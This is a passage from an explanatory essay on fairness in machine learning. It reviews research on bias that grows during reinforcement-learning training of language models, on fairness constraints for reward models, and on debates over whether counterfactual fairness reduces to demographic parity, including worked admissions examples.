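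Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the best scores from the judges, and its remaining faults were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers. But all the objectives only slowed the growth of bias. Reward Expectation Matching, for example, ended with a DiscrimEval gap far larger than the starting model's. Doubling the weight of the best objective's penalty reduced the gap further, but it also lowered rewards, accuracy on the equal-treatment questions and the judges' scores.

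Response Matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but much worse in free-form replies. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, one model described a champion of gender inclusion, but for a male executive it described a strategic leader and added a section on why gender doesn't matter. The two replies begin similarly and then diverge, because a small difference in the choice of one word can change everything after it. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, failed to detect the problem even with plain GRPO, which appeared less biased on the test than the starting model although its free-form replies got worse.

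The experiment's individual judgements are noisy. Each judge saw one reply at a time and had to imagine the reply to the other group. The judges' agreement on invariant pairs, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many replies reduces the noise, but not any bias that all three judges share. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model, so how fast bias grows with other models is unknown.

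### Constraints on the reward model

Since the reward model contributes to the problem, another option is to correct it before it trains anything. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness constraint to the reward model's own training. The total cost is

preference loss + λ × violation of the constraint,

and the method raises λ for as long as the violation persists. They try three constraints. One is demographic parity, another equalises error rates between groups, and they call the third counterfactual fairness. The third requires equal averages for, say, women and men within each age group, where age is something the model may take into account. It compares real groups and uses no counterfactual versions of anyone, so it is closer to demographic parity within age groups than to the 2017 definition.

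All three constraints concern how confidently the reward model ranks the reply that people preferred above the one they rejected. This confidence can be equal for women and men even if the model scores warm replies higher for women and lists higher for men, as long as the human raters had the same preferences. The constraints therefore don't directly address the bonus for tailored replies that Demir and colleagues found.

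The fairness constraints did reduce bias on BBQ. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity and to 10.6 with the constraint called counterfactual fairness. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Bias scores also fell for two other models. But BBQ did not detect the bias that Demir and colleagues found in free-form replies.

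Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained against the constrained reward model will be at least as fair, apart from a small error, as one trained against an ordinary reward model. Under that guarantee, bias could still grow during training, as long as it grew no faster than it would have otherwise. In their main tests, the reward model chose among multiple-choice answers or ten generated replies, so the results provide little evidence about what happens over a thousand steps of training.

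### Equal answers as the default

Demir and colleagues treat equal answers as the default. They count positively framed requests as invariant, and anyone who labels a pair dependent has to state what content should differ. This is a sensible rule for everyday advice. In one of their examples, a white person and a Black person ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. The reply to the Black person recommended Black-led institutions and churches, and claimed that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster than those who don't. The person asked only about saving, and users who might welcome the recommendations can ask for them. Wang and colleagues want models to recognise more differences between groups, but they also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair and makes those differences seem fixed.

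Defaulting to the same answer is riskier when the harm depends on the group. Wang and colleagues argue that wrongly calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than saying the same of an atheist, because it repeats a stereotype. Online moderators often have to decide which posts need urgent attention as well as which to remove. A model that ranks the two insults equally will give the Muslim target less protection than the harm warrants. Wang and colleagues also cite medical research in which models that ignored group differences could be worse at correcting racial disparities.

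A developer could try to get the benefits of both approaches by pairing only prompts that should get equivalent replies. Demir and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of prompts, applying the new objectives to invariant pairs and the ordinary reward to everything else. On dependent pairs, the resulting model's scores from the judges stayed close to the starting model's, while plain GRPO's scores fell. Replies to agnostic pairs also improved, whether the judges favored equal treatment or relevant differences.

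But the separation was incomplete. Training with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching led to fewer correct answers than plain GRPO on Wang and colleagues' questions that call for a distinction, and the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as under plain GRPO. The spillover was milder than in the toxicity classifier, where pairing harmless comments almost erased the distinctions in toxic ones, but part of the benefit was lost too.

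Tests of equal treatment therefore need both questions where the two groups should be treated alike and questions that call for a distinction. A model that always answered that the groups should be treated alike would get all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. The labels also need scrutiny. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable views, and they plan to release the pairs without the judges' rubrics to avoid presenting those views as the truth.

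Whether equal answers should be the default depends on which mistake does more harm. Giving two people the same savings advice does little harm, even if one of them could have used something more specific. It does more harm to miss an insult because the same sentence would be harmless about another group, or to ignore a difference in medical risk. In those cases, the developer should have to justify giving equal answers.

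## Whether the counterfactual can be known, and whether it asks more than equal group rates

A developer who wants two versions of a person to get the same answer still has to construct the second version, and the data may not show what that version should be.

Recall the two models of the test scores that fit the same data, with U standard normal in both:

- Model 1: X = A + U
- Model 2: X = A + (1 − 2A)U

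Both models give women a score of U, but men get 1 + U under Model 1 and 1 − U under Model 2. Men's scores form the same bell curve around 1 in both models, so no number of test results could be evidence for one over the other.

Yet our applicant would have scored 1.5 as a man under Model 1 and 0.5 under Model 2. In Model 2, her propagated counterfactual is the same record as her direct flip.

An experiment would not reveal an individual's counterfactual score either. Suppose the men's advantage comes from coaching, and a school coaches a random half of its girls. The school would learn how much coaching raises the average score, but it would see each girl's score only with coaching or only without it.

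Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, expresses the missing information as a single number, ρ. Each person has one score they would get as a woman and one they would get as a man, and ρ is the correlation between the two across people. We can learn the average and spread of each score from the data, but not ρ, because we never observe both scores for the same person. In Model 1, ρ is 1, and in Model 2 it is −1. For values in between, our applicant's score as a man is partly random.

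| ρ | Her average score as a man | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row fits the data equally well. Few people would believe Model 2, but a ρ of 0.5 is quite plausible, since coaching may suit some pupils better than others. The equation X = A + U rules out that possibility. Silva, who helped write the 2017 definition, warns that even experts can get confused about what such an equation means. He also cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls some counterfactual assumptions metaphysical because no experiment could refute them.

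### Bounds instead of a single answer

Data can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose a university admits everyone who passes a test, and 40% of women and 60% of men pass. We want to know the chance that a woman who failed would have passed as a man. There are four kinds of applicant: those who would pass as either sex, as neither, only as a man, or only as a woman. Assume that each kind makes up the same share of women as of men.

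If nobody would pass only as a woman, then 40% would pass as either sex, 20% only as a man and 40% as neither. A third of the women who failed would then have passed as men. At the other extreme, 40% would pass only as women and 60% only as men, so every woman who failed would have passed as a man. The chance that a woman who failed would have passed as a man is therefore between 33% and 100%, and the rule is unfair at every value in that range. If 50% of each group had passed, the range would have been 0 to 100%, and the data could not have shown whether the rule was fair.

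Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, developed bounds on counterfactual fairness for cases where the data do not determine it. *PC-Fairness* (2019) addresses the same problem for effects along chosen causal paths. According to that paper, the simplifying assumptions earlier researchers used to avoid the problem may severely damage a model's predictions.

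Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate such ranges for any data made up of categories:

1. An algorithm finds the causal graphs that fit the data, and the researcher discards those that contradict what people already know.
2. For each remaining graph, the method repeatedly draws a possible mix of the different kinds of people, keeping only to mixes that agree with the data.
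3. It computes the fairness measure for each draw and reports the range that contains most of the results.

If the range leaves out the extreme draws, its width depends partly on the researcher's starting assumptions. In the university example, no amount of data would show whether 40% was more likely than 90%.

Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found that African-American defendants got higher scores through what they call a spurious effect, which comes from common causes of race and the score. They give birthplace as an example of a common cause. Changing a defendant's race would not change where she was born, so the 2017 definition does not count this difference as unfair.

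### Hidden causes and uncertain graphs

A hidden common cause can also mislead a researcher who has drawn all the other arrows correctly. Suppose sex affects education and education affects a test score:

education = A + U₁, score = 0.5 × education + U₂.

The researcher assumes that U₁ and U₂ are unrelated, uses a regression to predict the score from education, and bases the forecast on the part of the score that education doesn't predict. But family wealth raises both U₁ and U₂, so they have a correlation of 0.5. Each has a standard deviation of 1. If half the applicants are women, the regression gives education a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the supposedly fair forecast is score − 0.9 × education. If a woman had been a man, she would have had one more point of education and half a point more on the test, so her forecast would have been 0.4 lower.

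Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) study this problem in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. According to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, they keep the graph fixed, vary how strongly the hidden factors are correlated, and bound the resulting unfairness. In this example the gap is 0.8 times the correlation, so a researcher who is sure the correlation is at most 0.1 can conclude that the gap is at most 0.08. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of an attribute.

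Another response is to train a model to be fair under several causal models at once, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). Their relaxed definition allows the two predictions to differ by a small amount, and by more with a small probability.

Suppose, in our two-model example, that the outcome to predict equals X − A and the forecast is b(X − A). Under Model 1 the forecast is fair whatever b is. Under Model 2 changing a person's sex changes the forecast by 2b times the size of U, so it is fair only if b = 0. If training minimizes the squared error plus λ times the average squared change under each model, the best b is 1/(1 + 4λ). Without the penalty, b would be 1 and the forecast would be perfect. With λ = 1, b is 0.2, and the squared error is only 36% lower than if everyone got the same forecast. Including an implausible model can therefore make the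 forecast much less accurate, and the researcher still has to decide which models to include.

The causal graph may also be uncertain, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* resamples the data many times, searches for graphs that fit each sample, and generates a counterfactual for each person under every graph. In an artificial dataset, changing the attribute turned an average of 20.5% of a classifier's negative predictions positive, with a range of 0 to 60%. When the researchers specified that no other variable caused the attribute, the average rose to 57.9%, with a range of 50% to 66.7%.

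They also tested a classifier that predicted reoffending without using race as an input. They excluded causal graphs in which anything caused race, sex or age, which left 352 graphs. Changing defendants' race from white to Black turned 26.5% (range 24.5% to 29.1%) of the predictions that they would not reoffend into predictions that they would.

These narrow ranges reflect only uncertainty about the graph. The method assumes there are no hidden variables, and in these tests it used linear equations. Models 1 and 2 have the same graph, with one arrow from A to X, so a linear fit would always produce Model 1.

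### When the data leave people out

Law schools have records only of people who applied. Suppose Model 1 is true and only people who scored at least 1 apply. Women then need a U of at least 1, and men need a U of at least 0. Among applicants, women average 1.53 on the test and men average 1.80, so a researcher who compared them would estimate the effect of sex as 0.27 instead of 1. For a woman who scored 1.5, the researcher would generate a male counterfactual with a score of 1.77 instead of the correct 2.5.

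Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic raised this kind of problem in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022). In an example that Silva quotes, a disability halves the time a person can study. Anyone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional and would have done extremely well without it. Yet the usual method gives this candidate the counterfactual of an average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair by that standard treats the candidate as average.

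Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise exceptional candidates. If two people have the same score and only one had to overcome a disadvantage, that person would have scored higher without it. A predictor that takes into account both the actual and counterfactual versions of each person will rank the disadvantaged person at least as high as the other.

His reply is correct if the causal model is correct. Suppose a woman and a man both scored 1.5. Her U is 1.5 and his is 0.5, so a predictor based on U puts her one point ahead. But a researcher who estimated U from the applicants alone, by subtracting each group's average, would put her only 0.27 ahead. Her estimated U would be close to zero, making her look average, as Fawkes and colleagues feared.

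### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

If nobody can check the counterfactual, a researcher might prefer demographic parity, which doesn't need one. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two standards are nearly the same.

They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. Their proof assumes that the background factors U are independent of the attribute:

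1. For each woman, a fair predictor gives the same distribution of predictions whether she stays a woman or becomes a man.
2. Averaging over all women, their actual predictions have the same distribution as the predictions they would have received as men.
3. Women and men have the same distribution of U, so the women's predictions as men have the same distribution as the men's actual predictions.
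4. Women's and men's actual predictions therefore have the same distribution.

Researchers can therefore compare the groups' predictions as a check. If the predictions differ, either the predictor is unfair or the assumption is false. In the education example, this comparison would have exposed the hidden cause, because men's forecasts were 0.4 lower on average. Fawkes and colleagues had proved the same result a few months earlier.

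For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They treat its output as the estimate of a person's background factors and define a new predictor that returns this estimate. Changing the attribute while holding the estimate fixed cannot change the prediction, so they call the new predictor counterfactually fair.

They also compared six methods on the law school data. Three were meant to represent the three levels of Kusner and colleagues. Two others adjusted the predictions without considering causes. One rescaled each group's predictions to the same average and spread, and the other found each person's percentile within their own group and gave them the prediction at that percentile in the whole population. The sixth was an ordinary regression. They tested whether predictions differed between the four groups formed by race and sex, where a p-value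 below 0.05 suggests a difference.

| Method | Typical error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.881 | Below 0.001 |
| Level 1, without race and sex | 0.933 | Below 0.001 |
| Level 2, inferred knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3, remainders | 0.908 | Below 0.001 |
| Rescaling | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple methods beat all three causal ones. The table supports this for Level 2, which was less accurate and no closer to parity. But Level 3 was more accurate than either simple method, and lost only because it failed the parity test. The simple methods enforce parity directly, so they were bound to pass. Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 1 was just a blind model, and Silva objects that this is the opposite of what the 2017 paper intended.

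The failure of Level 3 also showed that the remainders it uses, which are supposed to be background factors, differed between the groups. Either the equations were wrong or the sample was selected, and the data do cover only people admitted to law school.

### Testing the claim on the example

The score X − A satisfies demographic parity, because it has a standard normal distribution among both women and men. Our applicant scores 0.5. If she had been a man, she would still have scored 0.5 under Model 1, but −0.5 under Model 2. The score is counterfactually fair under Model 1 but not under Model 2, although both models fit the data perfectly.

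Silva gives a general version of this counterexample, in which a predictor satisfies parity for every value of ρ, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ. He objects that Rosenblatt and Witter treat a number they have calculated as if it were a real cause of the record. Applying their construction to X − A means treating X − A as the background factor, which amounts to assuming Model 1.

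Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting where they have only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice. Their claim is defensible if it means that every predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model. When predictions have the same distribution for women and men, one can pair every woman with a man who gets the same prediction and declare the two each other's counterfactuals. But this doesn't show that the man is who she would have been as a man, so Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

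Defenders of counterfactual fairness still have a problem. When the proof's assumption holds, equal predictions across groups are not enough to show that a model is fair, although unequal predictions can show that it is unfair. Any requirement of counterfactual fairness beyond parity then depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

The two sides also disagree about whether a method should preserve the order of people within each group. The simple methods do, while the causal methods considerably rearranged a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter trust a stable order more. Silva replies that we should expect methods using different information to rank people differently, especially when the data predict grades this poorly. Under Model 2, preserving the order would even be a mistake, because the men with the lowest scores have the highest U.

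Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity either. If birthplace affects race and race does not affect birthplace, a prediction based only on birthplace is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but its distribution may differ between racial groups. Fawkes and colleagues read the 2017 paper as requiring any cause of a sensitive attribute to be treated as sensitive too, which would rule out such predictions. Silva says the definition never required this and takes responsibility for the confusing paragraph. Path-specific standards also allow unequal predictions. The rule X − A + D from the admissions example gives men half a point more on average because it keeps the effect of sex on department choice.

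### When the two standards coincide

In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case, even if a hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. They assume that no hidden factor affects both sex and either of these, and that the sample is free of selection bias. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, so under these assumptions its decisions did not meet the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness.

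Most people who discuss the case want to know the answer to a narrower question, whether sex affected decisions directly. A researcher can answer it by comparing women and men within each department if no hidden factor affects both department and admission. The original analysts found no significant difference within departments. But the statistician William Kruskal objected that a factor such as state of residence might affect both, which would make that comparison misleading.

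Bhadane and colleagues therefore use a test that allows for such factors. If sex had no direct effect, nobody would be admitted to a department as a woman and rejected by the same department as a man. Then the share of women who apply to a department and get in, plus the share of men who apply there and are rejected, cannot exceed 100%. The same holds with the sexes reversed. The Berkeley data satisfy these limits, so some model without direct discrimination fits them. Models with discrimination fit them too, and Bhadane and colleagues call the question "undecidable".

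The test can detect only extreme discrimination. A department can break the limit only if its share of all women applicants plus its share of all men applicants is more than 100%. That is unlikely when applicants are spread over six departments, as in the data Bhadane and colleagues used.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* equates counterfactual fairness with parity among people who share the same stable trait V. It assumes that V is independent of the sensitive attribute and can be determined from a person's record and attribute. Under these assumptions, parity within every level of V implies parity overall, but not the reverse.

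The study tested both kinds of parity on Black and white law students, inferring V once with Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model and once with an autoencoder. The table gives the remaining unfairness as a multiple of the uncorrected model's.

| Source of V | Parity enforced | Counterfactual unfairness | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 model | Overall | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Level 2 model | Within levels of V | 0.009 | 0.002 |
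| Autoencoder | Overall | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Within levels of V | 0.2 | 0.769 |

With the Level 2 model, overall parity removed 91% of the measured counterfactual unfairness, so the two standards nearly agreed. With the autoencoder, overall parity made it more than 16 times as large, and parity within levels of V left most of the difference between groups in place. The autoencoder's V probably differed between the groups, which would violate the assumption that V is independent of race. The two standards can therefore look almost equivalent or sharply opposed on the same law school records, depending on how the researcher infers V.

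Inferring counterfactual fairness from parity requires a stronger assumption about individuals. In our example, parity would be enough if we knew that each person would hold the same rank among men as among women, as Model 1 implies, and if we used a predictor that rises with the test score in both groups. Under parity, the predictor must then depend only on X − A, which equals U.

### What the definitions do to admissions policies

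Even a college that knew the right causal model might not want to choose its students by these definitions. Nilforoshan and colleagues analyse four of them, of which only the first restricts the effect of race on decisions:

- Path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as the case where every causal route counts.
- Counterfactual equalised odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not.
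- Conditional principal fairness, which requires equal rates among people who are alike in chosen features and in whether they would graduate if admitted and if rejected.
- Counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted.

Their results cover different definitions.

| Result | Definitions covered | Conclusion |
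|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | The first three | For almost every population, some unrestricted policy is better for every decision-maker considered |
| Theorem 2 | Path-specific and counterfactual fairness, given a person's whole record | Under certain conditions, decisions can depend only on features that the attribute does not affect |
| Proposition 2 | Counterfactual predictive parity | Some unrestricted policy is better for every decision-maker considered, if the target group has a lower average graduation rate and graduation chances follow a particular family of distributions |

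In the college example, a policy that is better for every decision-maker need not be better for every racial group. The decision-makers all value graduation and give some weight, possibly zero, to admitting more students from an underrepresented group. Suppose a college admits half of each group by lottery. It could produce more graduates with the same racial mix by instead admitting the half of each group most likely to graduate. It could then give up a little of that gain to admit more students from the underrepresented group, and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

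Silva says counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions, and a college can pursue other aims when it decides whom to admit. This is a reasonable answer to Theorem 1, because a college could combine a fair forecast of grades with a minimum intake from some group.

Theorem 2 is harder to avoid. Suppose a student with any test score could have had any other score if her race had been different. Under counterfactual fairness, the students with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average they would have had with the other race, taken over all the scores they might have had. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum, so every student in the other group must have that same chance. Repeating the argument extends this to everyone, so the college has to hold a lottery. If it also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could select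 students by age but not by test score. The same reasoning applies to a forecast of grades based only on the recorded scores and race.

Nilforoshan and colleagues note an exception when changing race shifts every score by the same constant. They expect such cases to be rare, but Model 1 is one, with sex in place of race. Under Model 1, the university could admit women who score above 0.5 and men who score above 1.5. Under Model 2, it could admit women who score above 0.5 and men who score below 0.5. If ρ were 0.5, it would have to hold a lottery. The university's existing test scores would look the same in all three cases.
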